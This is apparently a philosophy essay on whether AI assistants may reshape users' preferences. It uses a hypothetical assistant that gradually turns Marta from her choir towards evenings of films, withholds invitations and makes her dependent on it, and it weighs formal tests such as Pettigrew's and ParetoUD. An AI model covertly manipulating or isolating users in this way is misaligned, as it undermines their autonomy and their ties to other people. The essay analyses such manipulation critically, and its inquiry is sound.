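Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates nudges that help people get what they already want, or overcome a lack of self-control, from nudges that shape what they want afterwards. An assistant that reminds Marta about choir practice helps her do what she already wants, whereas Cultivate shapes what she will want. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's observation that people may be happy, and possibly grateful, after a nudge they didn't want in advance.

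Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no definite answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think comparing welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

Pettigrew thinks the test can also give the wrong answer. In the adoption example discussed earlier, which he calls Happy Parent, the nudge passes because the man comes to love the child, even though the government overrode his aims and knew the nudge would change them.

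The same pattern appears in decisions people make for themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls it "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a choice like Clare's. Because of a virus, a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and she can avoid this by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait. Her future gladness is a poor reason to conceive now, since it would come from her attachment to that particular child.

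An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after. Deborah fails the first check because she would now much rather have the healthy child. The man in Happy Parent also fails it, as does Marta, whose present self rates Leave 6 and Cultivate 2.

But the repair doesn't work for the reluctant parent discussed earlier, whose case Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent. The table gives the values in both cases. If either man stays childless, his values don't change.

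| | Childless life | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes both checks. Yet he would give up a life he values at 120 for one he would then value at 12. The checks show which life he prefers at each time, but not how far his enthusiasm for both has fallen.

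### Pettigrew's revised test

Pettigrew keeps both checks but applies them to the person's global utilities, using the weights the person gives their different selves at each time. In his examples, the present self has three quarters of the weight before the decision and the later self has the rest.

For Happy Parent, the first check gives:

Parenthood: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

Childless life: ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

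As before, parenthood in Unhappy Parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 against 120 for the childless life, so that nudge fails. The nudge in Happy Parent passes the first check by 38 to 12. It also passes the second, because after adopting, the man gives most of the weight to his self as a parent. If that self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 98.

This is the right result for Unhappy Parent, but the result for Happy Parent is odd. Pettigrew began by criticising Thaler and Sunstein's test for allowing that nudge, and his own test allows it too. He argues that the man should base his decision on more than his present tastes, and that his global utilities favour adoption even before he adopts. Readers who objected to the nudge because the man doesn't want children may not be satisfied by this explanation.

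### Setting the later self's score

An assistant that shapes Marta's tastes over several years might have some control over how much she enjoys the result, whereas a government that nudges a man to adopt can't decide how much he will love the child. Pettigrew doesn't discuss this possibility, but his formula shows what such an assistant could do.

Suppose the person values her unchanged life at *s* throughout, her present self values the changed life at *p*, and her changed self would value it at *c*. If her present self's weight is α, the change passes the first check when αp + (1 − α)c is greater than *s*, which means

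c > s + (α / (1 − α)) × (s − p)

With a weight α of three quarters, α / (1 − α) is 3, so the changed self must value the new life 3 points above *s* for every point by which the present self prefers the unchanged life. In Happy Parent, the man now prefers the unchanged life by 4 points, so any later score above 12 + (3 × 4) = 24 passes, and his is 128. The same rule gives Marta's earlier threshold of 18.

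If the assistant could raise the cultivated selves' score from 9 to 19, Cultivate would pass, 6.25 to 6, even though Marta's present objection would be as strong as before.

The second check adds no protection, because by then a cultivated self has most of the weight. Suppose Marta's self in year six has three quarters of the weight and her other five selves share the rest equally. Even if the cultivated selves give Cultivate 9 points each, it scores 8.65, against 6 for Leave.

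Developers could cap the scores. If no self could score a life above 10, Cultivate could never get more than 4 in the first check. But the same cap would block adoption in Happy Parent, which Pettigrew considers legitimate, and someone would have to justify setting it at 10 instead of 20.

An assistant could also influence the weights, which often depend on how much a person recognises herself in a future self. If the assistant persuaded Marta that the film lover would still be much like her, she might lower her present self's weight from three quarters to below three sevenths. Cultivate would then pass even with later scores of 9.

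Even without such interference, the weights are hard to discover. Pettigrew suggests looking at what a person says and has chosen, and at what other people say and choose. An assistant that talks to Marta every day has far more of this evidence than a government, though its conversations may have shaped some of it. Marta may also never have settled on any weights. In that case, Pettigrew requires strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, she would set weights that favour it, because he objects to governments shaping ends that people wouldn't have set for themselves. He concludes that the necessary knowledge is "hard to come by", whether or not a person has set her weights.

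### A veto for every reachable self

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that needs no weights. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable self considers it at least as good as inaction:

E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) | π] ≥ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) | π₀] for every θ in Θ

The left side is the total score that a self in state of mind θ would expect to give the assistant's policy π. The right side is the total she would expect to give inaction, π₀. A self is reachable if at least one policy the assistant could choose gives her any chance of existing. Each reachable self therefore has a veto.

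Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself. To keep the assistant from choosing inaction needlessly, Carroll and colleagues also require it to choose a Pareto-efficient policy from among those that pass. A passing policy is Pareto-efficient if no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others. Carroll and colleagues call the combined objective ParetoUD.

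In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can encourage either career or do nothing. The following scores are illustrative.

| | Stay undecided | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided self | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Self as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Self as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

All three selves prefer either career to remaining undecided, so under ParetoUD the AI should encourage one of the careers, but the rule doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a further voting rule could divide the gains fairly among the selves. Without such a rule, the AI or its developer would choose Taylor's career, and could pick the one that brought the company more business.

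The veto has a clear advantage over Pettigrew's test because a self's enthusiasm can't override it. If Marta's cultivated selves rated their lives at 9,000, her present self would still prefer Leave and could block Cultivate. The veto also doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's, because each self compares two policies on her own scale.

### Why inaction usually wins

Carroll and colleagues list results for five examples, and ParetoUD selects the default in four of them. Bob's usual self vetoes the conspiracy theories, and Derek's self as a poet vetoes the push into poetry. Diana's tired self vetoes the nudge to exercise, although her energetic self would welcome it. The news feed keeps showing ordinary news, which counts as doing nothing in that example.

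Any serious disagreement among the selves has this effect. It is enough that, for each thing the assistant could do, some self would rather it did nothing. The selves don't have to disagree about what would be best, as Taylor's do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action can satisfy everyone, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a product whose main effect is to change people's tastes, but less so for an assistant that could prevent serious harm.

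In the gambling case, for example, the future selves who will gamble if Marta gets no help can veto Help. Her present self, who wants help, can't veto Stand by, because the rule only lets selves veto actions.

Agreement among all the selves doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the fifth example, the AI frightens a man into drinking more water. ParetoUD selects this policy because his original self and his anxious self both think two units a day is better than one. But the anxious self is anxious in both of the cases he compares, so he has no way to object to having become anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

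Unhappy Parent shows the same weakness. The man prefers parenthood before the decision, and he would still prefer it whether he adopted or stayed childless. If we treat his values as the scores for the two policies, every self approves of the nudge, so none vetoes it and ParetoUD recommends adoption. Pettigrew's test prevents this because it compares how much he would value each life while leading it. But it can also let an assistant override Marta's objection with enough enthusiasm, which the veto prevents.

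### More capable assistants face more vetoes

Suppose Marta and all her natural selves would like her to learn to sail, and the assistant could book lessons. If it could also make her terrified of the sea by showing her hundreds of reports of drownings, then a terrified self is reachable. That self would veto the lessons, even if nobody intended to frighten Marta. A simpler assistant that couldn't frighten her in this way would be free to book them.

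Carroll and colleagues note that adding even an unreachable self to the list makes unambiguous desirability harder to achieve, because the policy has one more self to satisfy. The same applies when a more capable assistant can reach more selves. As a rough illustration, if each reachable self independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a policy, the chance that no self objects would be about 90 per cent with 10 reachable selves, 37 per cent with 100, and less than 1 per cent with 500.

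Real selves who differ only slightly would usually agree, so the chance of a policy passing would fall more slowly than if they were independent. A more capable assistant can also try more policies, and it might find one that combines sailing lessons with something the terrified self wants enough to make up for them. But each new ability can also add an objector to the selves the assistant could bring about, and a single objector is enough to block a policy.

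The veto has the welcome effect of giving developers who want an assistant to be free to help a reason to remove its ability to manipulate people, because the assistant could then no longer bring about some of the selves who would object. But it also gives developers a reason to falsely claim that they have removed this ability. To check the claim, someone would have to predict every state of mind that any sequence of the assistant's actions might produce in Marta.

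### A cultivated self can block her own restoration

Now suppose the assistant cultivated Marta's taste for films before anyone adopted the rule. She spends her evenings watching them and has lost touch with the choir. The developers then replace the assistant with one that follows ParetoUD and could gradually help her return to her old life. If the new assistant does nothing, she stays with the films. Her current self rates that life 9 and life with the choir 1, so she vetoes the return.

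If the new assistant could bring back something like her original self, that self would prefer the choir, but her preference can't overcome the veto. A rule that would have prevented the cultivation now protects its results. A company could therefore ignore the rule for a year, adopt it with great publicity, and keep every user it had changed. (Bob's case is different because he returns to his usual self when the AI stops, so inaction is enough to restore him.)

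There is a case for giving the cultivated self a veto, because she is the only Marta there is now, and she is happy. Changing her back against her will would repeat what the first assistant did to the woman in the choir. Anyone who opposes Cultivate because it defies Marta's current wishes has the same reason to oppose changing her back. To treat the two changes differently, developers would need a reason to give her present wishes less weight, and ParetoUD doesn't provide one.

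The problem would remain if inaction were defined as the life she would have had without the first assistant's influence. Helping her return to the choir might then count as following the baseline. Her current self would still prefer to keep the films, but she could veto only alternatives to the baseline, so the new definition would remove her protection.

### Smaller electorates and weaker vetoes

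Most of these difficulties come from giving vetoes to too many selves, so one option is to give a veto only to the present self. This blocks Cultivate. It also lets the assistant book the sailing lessons and help Marta stop gambling, if it acts while she still wants help. Once the addiction has taken hold, her present self is a gambler and can refuse. Diana can still refuse her workout.

The present self can also approve things that later selves will hate. Derek wants to be a poet, so he wouldn't veto the push into poetry. Giving a second veto to the self the policy would produce protects him, because Derek the poet would object. This is the same fix as asking both before and after, and it still fails the unhappy parent, who approves both times.

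We could also give a veto to the selves who would exist under inaction, so that a proposal needs the consent of everyone who would exist with it or without it. The terrified self would then have no say over sailing lessons that didn't frighten Marta. But this rule runs into the circle of preferences in Bykvist's example of three lives. Suppose a person could move between those lives more than once. She starts in life C, and the selves from C and B both prefer B, so the assistant moves her there. By the same kind of agreement, it then moves her from B to A and from A back to C, and it could repeat the sequence indefinitely. Under the full rule, the self from the third life would veto each of these moves, so it can be useful to consult selves from lives other than the two being compared.

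Alternatively, developers could keep the full list of reachable selves and require a supermajority instead of unanimity. If nine tenths had to consider a policy at least as good as inaction, a single terrified self couldn't block the sailing lessons. But the assistant's abilities affect the number of supporters as well as the number of objectors.

In the earlier pool of eleven selves, six preferred Leave and five preferred Cultivate, so Cultivate would fall well short of any supermajority. But the computer games example showed that the assistant can add supporters just by being able to give Marta other tastes. The middle column of the table shows how many supporters it would take to outvote the six objectors.

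| Share of selves who must approve | Supporters needed against the six objectors | Later years needed if only the selves under Cultivate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 12 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 18 | 3 |
| Nine tenths | 54 | 9 |
| 99 per cent | 594 | 99 |

Under unanimity, adding selves to the list can only add objections. Under a supermajority rule, it can also add support, so a more capable assistant may find it easier to get approval for what it wants to do. In the last column, only the selves who would exist under Cultivate vote. Her present self is the only objector, and each later year adds a supporter, so after nine years Cultivate has nine tenths of the vote.

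Ordinary supermajority rules work because officials can count the voters. It is much less clear whether a Marta who loves westerns and a Marta who loves thrillers are two selves or one. In the DR-MDP, they are two if the designer gives them different values of θ. A designer who split film lovers into many selves and choir singers into only a few could get Cultivate past any threshold below 100 per cent. Grouping similar selves would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to decide which selves were similar enough.

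A more promising rule would require approval from a supermajority of the reachable selves and also give the present self a veto. Marta could refuse Cultivate when it was first proposed, however many film lovers the assistant could produce, and a few unlikely objectors couldn't stop her from learning to sail. The rule would still let the unhappy parent adopt, so it would also need something like Pettigrew's comparison. It would also leave Marta open to a series of small changes, each approved by a present self whom the previous change had slightly altered.

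To stop such a series, developers could let the Marta who first switched on the assistant keep her veto for good. This would be milder than letting that first self score everything, since she could block the assistant's proposals but couldn't make it work against her later wishes. If she had thought sailing a waste of time, the assistant would still have no reason to keep the later Marta in the choir, but it couldn't help her find a boat in year three, so she would have to find one herself.

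## Does it matter how a self came to agree?

Good teachers also leave people with preferences they wouldn't otherwise have had, and a rule that excludes every influenced preference would exclude those too. A less drastic rule would let an influenced self vote as long as her preferences formed in an acceptable way.

Take Ines, who is fourteen, likes football and finds mathematics dull. Over six years, a tutor brings her to love mathematics. Over the same period, Marta's assistant brings Marta to love evenings in its company. Suppose that at the start both Ines and Marta rate being left alone 6 and being changed 2, and that afterwards both rate them 1 and 9. As with Bob and Diana, any method that uses only these scores has to treat the tutor and the assistant alike. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a case's formal structure may sometimes not be enough to identify the right verdict.

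Part of the trouble is that in Carroll and colleagues' model, a self can give a low score to an action that changes her, but she can't score the change itself. They suggest letting her do so, which would give the model meta-preferences, or preferences about how one's own preferences develop. But another score wouldn't protect Marta for long, because enough approving later selves could outweigh it too. *Constructive Alignment* instead treats meta-preferences as conditions that a policy must meet before anyone compares scores, though someone still has to specify those conditions.

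### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. Someone with an adaptive preference stops wanting what she can't have, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less. He argued that if people have stopped wanting what they were denied, their contentment is poor evidence that society has treated them fairly.

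Elster suggested that necessity can't have shaped a person's wish for something if she was free to have it and free not to. Ines passes this test because she could have gone on playing football. Whether Marta passes depends on what the assistant did. If it stopped passing on invitations, and she lost interest in the choir because it no longer seemed open to her, her taste for staying in is partly sour grapes. But if the choir kept a place for her every Thursday while she came to enjoy the assistant's company more, nothing was out of reach and her preference isn't adaptive.

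Elster treated manipulation by other people as a separate phenomenon, so he didn't offer this test as a way to detect it. The test can also be too strict. A dancer who injures her knee may come to love teaching only because she can no longer perform, and few people would discount her love for that reason.

### Approval on reflection

Nobody chooses all her ends from nothing. As Pettigrew notes, the chain of reasons must start outside the person, for example with her family, her society or the media. Many liberal philosophers therefore ask only that she endorse her ends when she reflects on them and on how she came to have them. Pettigrew associates this view with Gerald Dworkin.

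At twenty, Ines thinks about her tutor's methods and is grateful. Marta, in year five, can read a full account of what the assistant did and be grateful too, so both pass a test of informed approval. But the assistant has changed the values by which Marta judges her past, so her approval is also a product of its work.

Dworkin saw the danger, and his 1976 paper on autonomy and behaviour control also required "procedural independence", which means that other people must not have influenced a person in ways that undermine her ability to reflect. This excludes hypnosis and probably some kinds of deception. It is less clear that it excludes Cultivate, because Marta reasons as well as she ever did and only the values she reasons from have changed. We would need a way to tell good influence from bad before we could say that the assistant undermined her reflection while the tutor improved Ines's.

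Researchers have nevertheless built endorsement into their measurements. Sharma and colleagues used a model to classify conversations and told it to count a change in someone's values as a distortion if the person didn't endorse it or if it conflicted with their "authentic values". They added that some changes are appropriate, because people refine their values through reflection and dialogue. The first condition wouldn't cover a contented Marta, and applying the second would require knowing which of her values were authentic.

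*Constructive Alignment* has a formal version of the endorsement test:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's state of mind at the end, and D is how dissatisfied she is at that point with what happened. D is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. Since both of Marta's options are self-endorsing, the rule permits both. The paper mentions that designers could ask for endorsement over a period instead of only at the end, which would help if the period included the self who objected.

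### What suits her

Connie Rosati distinguishes what suits a person from what someone has changed her to fit, which gives another way to separate the cases. The tutor may have noticed that Ines enjoys patterns and dislikes being told answers, and then shown her a kind of mathematics she had never met at school. If so, he found something that already suited her. Marta is sociable and sleeps better after singing. The assistant changed her to fit evenings alone by working on her until she stopped minding them.

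The verdicts reverse, though, if a few details change. Marta might be a shy person who joined the choir to please her mother, and Ines might have no gift for mathematics and a tutor who needs a success. A test of suitability therefore depends on the person as well as the method. That seems right, but it requires somebody who knows the person well. An assistant that has talked to someone every day may know them best, but it could also change their temperament.

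In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati tied a person's good more closely to that person's own judgement. Roughly, something can be good for her only if she would care about it for herself under suitable conditions. Conditions are suitable if she would accept their authority when she is in an ordinary, clear-headed state, not drugged or hypnotised.

Ines could accept "after working on good problems for a year" as a fair condition for finding out what she likes, while Marta could reject "after a year of evenings chosen to weaken my other attachments". This looks like the right distinction, whether or not either of them enjoys the result. But it depends on when we ask. By year five, Marta loves the assistant in her ordinary, clear-headed state, and she may see nothing wrong with the conditions that led her to love it.

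### Who directs the change?

Nora Ammann, who studies how AI systems affect human values, judges a change in values entirely by the process that produced it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that an AI system should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Ines away from mathematics because she currently dislikes it would violate the second duty.

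Ammann's provisional criterion is how far the person directs the change herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. This fits ordinary education imperfectly. If Ines's parents hired the tutor over her protests, she directed very little at first. She might direct much more later, by choosing which problems to work on and arguing with her tutor's proofs. Most schooling begins this way, so a workable criterion would have to include whether the person's control grows.

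Marta's case is difficult in the opposite way. She installed the assistant herself and could have declined its suggestion on any evening, so she was in charge of each evening's choice. But no one ever asked whether she wanted to become a person who preferred its company. To apply the criterion to her, we have to ask who directed the overall trend, and she had little control over that because she didn't know about it.

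Being able to change course also helps only people who want to. In year five, Marta can still delete the assistant in ten seconds, but it has removed her wish to do so.

### An ideal version of the voter

Since actual selves can be won over, we could let an ideal one judge. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged reward objective:

U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ\*)

Here every step is scored according to θ\*, the one state of mind that the designers regard as correct. In a well-known 2004 proposal of this kind, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Marta's assistant would then gain nothing if she became easier to please, because the ideal Marta's scores would stay the same.

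As Carroll and colleagues point out, the designers have to choose θ\*, and they can't work out which choice is right from the person's changing preferences. The objective can also lead an AI to change the person. If θ\* is the Derek who longs to be a poet, then by this objective the AI should push him into the life he will hate.

Discovering what an ideal self wants is harder still. One method is to observe what people do and correct for their mistakes. But a model that assumes people choose well may infer that a bad chess player is trying to lose. Designers need to know which moves are mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that behaviour alone doesn't always reveal people's biases. The other method is to put people in ideal conditions and ask them. But the philosopher Roderick Firth, who developed an ideal-observer theory in 1952, thought that such an observer would have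 to be omniscient, and no experiment can make a person omniscient.

In a 1995 paper, Rosati doubted that the idea of a single fully informed version of a person makes sense. To know what a life is like from the inside, someone may have to adopt the outlook of a person who leads it, and some outlooks exclude others. Marta can't appreciate a solitary life as a contented recluse does while also appreciating the choir as a devoted member does. If she has to try them in turn, the order could affect which she prefers. Whoever chose the order would then have some of the power that the ideal self was supposed to take from the assistant.

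### Permission, disclosure and a way back

A simpler remedy is to ask the actual Marta, before the process starts, whether the assistant may choose her entertainment in order to change what she enjoys, in steps too small for her to notice. Before-and-after tests measure whether a person wants the result, but this question is about the method. She could refuse the method and still be open to new tastes. She also wouldn't have to imagine how she will feel in year five. She would only have to judge a way of being influenced, and she can draw on a lifetime's experience of friends and salesmen.

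Ines might refuse any tutor at fourteen, which is one reason we let parents decide for children. Adults have nobody in that role, so requiring their permission would prevent some changes they would have been glad of. Permission also means little if a company gets it through a tick-box from someone impatient to start using the product.

Another proposal is to allow only influence that still works after the influencer has disclosed it. Ines's tutor can tell her, "I'm giving you this puzzle because I think you'll get hooked," and she may get hooked anyway. If the assistant told Marta that it had chosen tonight's film to make her miss the choir less, she would probably go to rehearsal.

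But some harmless influence stops working when people know about it. Pettigrew notes that a person who learns why an option is at the top of a list may pick another just to be contrary. The opposite error is more worrying, because some influence works even on people who know about it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots moved people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the shifts lasted 14 days. Participants found the persuasive chatbots about as likable and convincing as neutral ones. The researchers infer that people were largely unaware of the attempt to persuade them, although someone could notice it and still give the same ratings. They also cite an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes to social issues even when those people had been explicitly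 warned.

If a warning doesn't weaken an influence, the influence passes the disclosure test for the wrong reason. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it gives Marta a chance to refuse, but it has to come early enough for her to act on it. Her continued use of the assistant afterwards doesn't prove she has judged the influence and accepted it.

We could also require that the change be reversible. But Elster thought that preferences formed by mere adaptation tend to reverse when circumstances change, while those formed by learning tend to last. Ines can't easily lose her pleasure in a good proof, and nobody would hold that against her tutor. So it makes more sense to require that the person can return to her old life than that she can recover her old feelings. For Marta, this means that if she left the assistant, the choir would still have her, her friends would still know her, and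 she could manage her own diary.

Regular breaks would help her find out whether she can. The assistant might withdraw for one month a year, as a tutor does in the summer. If Ines still does puzzles in August, her interest no longer depends on her tutor. If Marta spends the month waiting for the assistant to return, she has learned something about her preference, but not necessarily that it is mistaken, since people can miss a friend without being wrong about the friendship.

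A firm right to turn back can conflict with what a person wants for herself. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, wanted to make turning back difficult. She chose that restriction openly and for her own reasons. A reasonable rule could let people bind themselves this way, perhaps with a time limit in case they are wrong, while forbidding an assistant to bind them unasked.

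### Alternatives and outside judges

An assistant could keep a person's alternatives in view. It could pass on every invitation from the choir, mention that an old friend is in town, and avoid scheduling films on Thursdays. This addresses the sour-grapes version of Marta's case. It also lets her compare her options, so that her approval in year five rests on more than the evenings the assistant supplied. But no one can keep every alternative in view, and a contented person may find constant reminders of her old life tiresome. The assistant could also still present the choir accurately but without warmth.

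For these reasons, someone other than the assistant should probably judge whether it is following the rules. Marta's friends would notice her absence, but they may be biased because they want her back. Auditors could compare many users and look for trends that no single user would see. They could check whether invitations got through, whether the assistant said what it was doing, and whether people who tried to leave managed to, all without having to decide whether films are better than singing.

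A judge who looks only at individual replies can get both cases wrong. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support people's control over their own lives. Under its scoring guide for value manipulation, an assistant loses five points for directly pressuring a user to abandon a value she has stated, and three for subtle tactics, such as raising counterarguments she didn't ask for. Suppose Ines says that she values sport and sees no point in study. A tutor who replies with an unexpected example of mathematics in football could lose three points. Marta's assistant might lose none, because it never argues with her about friendship and just makes staying at home a little more pleasant each week.

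The penalty has a purpose, because unsolicited argument from a persuasive machine can put pressure on people. But a good tutor challenges pupils openly, so they can answer back. A guide that penalises open challenge and overlooks gradual flattery could push developers towards influence that is harder to see.

### Conditions that pull against each other

*Constructive Alignment* proposes three conditions on how an AI may affect preferences, in addition to endorsement and limits on the size and speed of change. It presents them as one possible set, and they are useful partly because they cover what endorsement misses.

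Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. The assistant would break this rule if it persuaded Marta that her friends found her boring. The tutor fares well under the rule. Earlier research by the same authors found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting those beliefs alters the preferences. But the assistant could also comply if it told Marta nothing false and was very good company.

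Inner coherence concerns conflict between a person's layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. The rule adds up the conflict over time and sets a limit:

Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D is the amount of conflict at time *t*, sₜ is the situation, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight. Suppose that Marta starts to enjoy staying in while she still values loyalty to her friends, and that this causes 6 points of conflict a year. If the assistant takes three years to wear down her loyalty, the total without discounting is 18. If it takes one year, the total is 6. The formula therefore favours changing her quickly and completely over leaving her torn. The paper's own example is better, because it revises a practical goal to serve a deeper commitment, but the formula doesn't require that. The separate limit on speed discourages rapid change, so the result depends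 on how strictly designers set each number.

The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, comes closest to explaining the difference between Ines and Marta. When an AI is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future. Mathematics opens courses and careers to Ines, and she can still play football, while Marta's options have shrunk to what one product supplies. But the condition matters less as the system becomes more confident about a person's preferences, so an assistant that makes Marta more predictable also weakens her protection. Designers could avoid this by fully applying the condition to any preference the assistant may have helped to create, however certain it is that the person has it.

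### The argument from power

Pettigrew considers a man who hasn't decided how much weight to give his future self, but who would settle on weights that favour staying childless if he thought about it. The government nudges him into parenthood, and he comes to love it. On reflection he endorses his new ends, so by Dworkin's standard the nudge respected his autonomy. Pettigrew still thinks it was wrong, because the man shares authorship of his ends with the government, or more generally with an actor that has very significant power over his life.

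Pettigrew compares the nudge to party political propaganda in schools. Some people would object to both on principle, and others because a government with the power to shape what citizens want is likely to use it in ways that are bad by the citizens' existing standards. He makes an exception for ends that a person would have set for herself, since a government limited to those can't impose its own. He accepts that officials would have to rely on statistics about similar people, but denies that this treats anyone as unfree. If nearly everyone prefers an hour of pleasure to an hour of pain, we can predict the choice without denying that people make it freely.

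The argument seems weaker for AI developers than for governments, because developers can't tax or imprison anyone and a user who dislikes one assistant can switch to another. Advertisers have also long shaped people's tastes, and most societies allow this within limits. But the freedom to switch protects users only while they want to switch, and an assistant that leads its users to love it weakens that desire. It is also harder for outsiders to see what an assistant tells each user in private than to find propaganda in a textbook, which any parent can read.

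The scale of the influence also matters. A teacher with 30 new pupils a year for 40 years influences 1,200 people, and thousands of other teachers influence their own pupils in different directions. If a developer has 100 million users and an update leads one in a hundred to prefer the assistant to their friends, the update has changed a million people in the same direction. The version of Pettigrew's argument that appeals to likely consequences therefore extends fairly easily to large developers. *Constructive Alignment* reaches a compatible conclusion, that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence.

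But power can't be the whole explanation. State schools teach mathematics to nearly every child, often hoping that the children will come to love it, and few people regard this as propaganda. Part of the difference is that a governing party gains much less from pupils who love algebra than from voters who love the party. A private tutor who made Ines dependent on his lessons would be more like Marta's assistant, even though he has hardly any power.

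Shaping people's ends seems most objectionable when a powerful actor does it to its own advantage. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one form of this "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become its users' preferences through long use. The paper supports fitting models to individuals but acknowledges that a model with information about someone's values and weaknesses can also manipulate her more easily. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can be very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare. By the same reasoning, Marta's subscription payments are weak evidence that the assistant has been good for her.

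### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when they want working code and don't want to learn programming. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic thinks something has probably gone wrong.

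In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether through manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the wider world. It discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, including when a user regards the assistant as a companion.

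Several of these rules have the same weaknesses as the philosophical tests they resemble. In year five, Marta would, on reflection, endorse her reliance, so requiring her reflective endorsement would no longer protect her. A rule against hidden agendas applies well to an assistant that plans to change her, but an assistant with a trained habit of suggesting one more film may have no agenda to hide and nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

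The rules about other people are harder to satisfy by changing Marta's mind. An auditor could check whether she still sees her friends without asking how she feels about the assistant. An assistant that took those rules seriously would have passed the choir's invitations on to her in the first year, while she still wanted to accept them. But some people will see less of their friends for good reasons, so an auditor who finds a drop in contact should ask why before reaching a verdict.

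Published rules also work only as well as the training that puts them into effect. In *Claude's new constitution*, the post introducing the document, Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. Neither company's document includes figures on whether people who use an assistant for years keep their other friendships.
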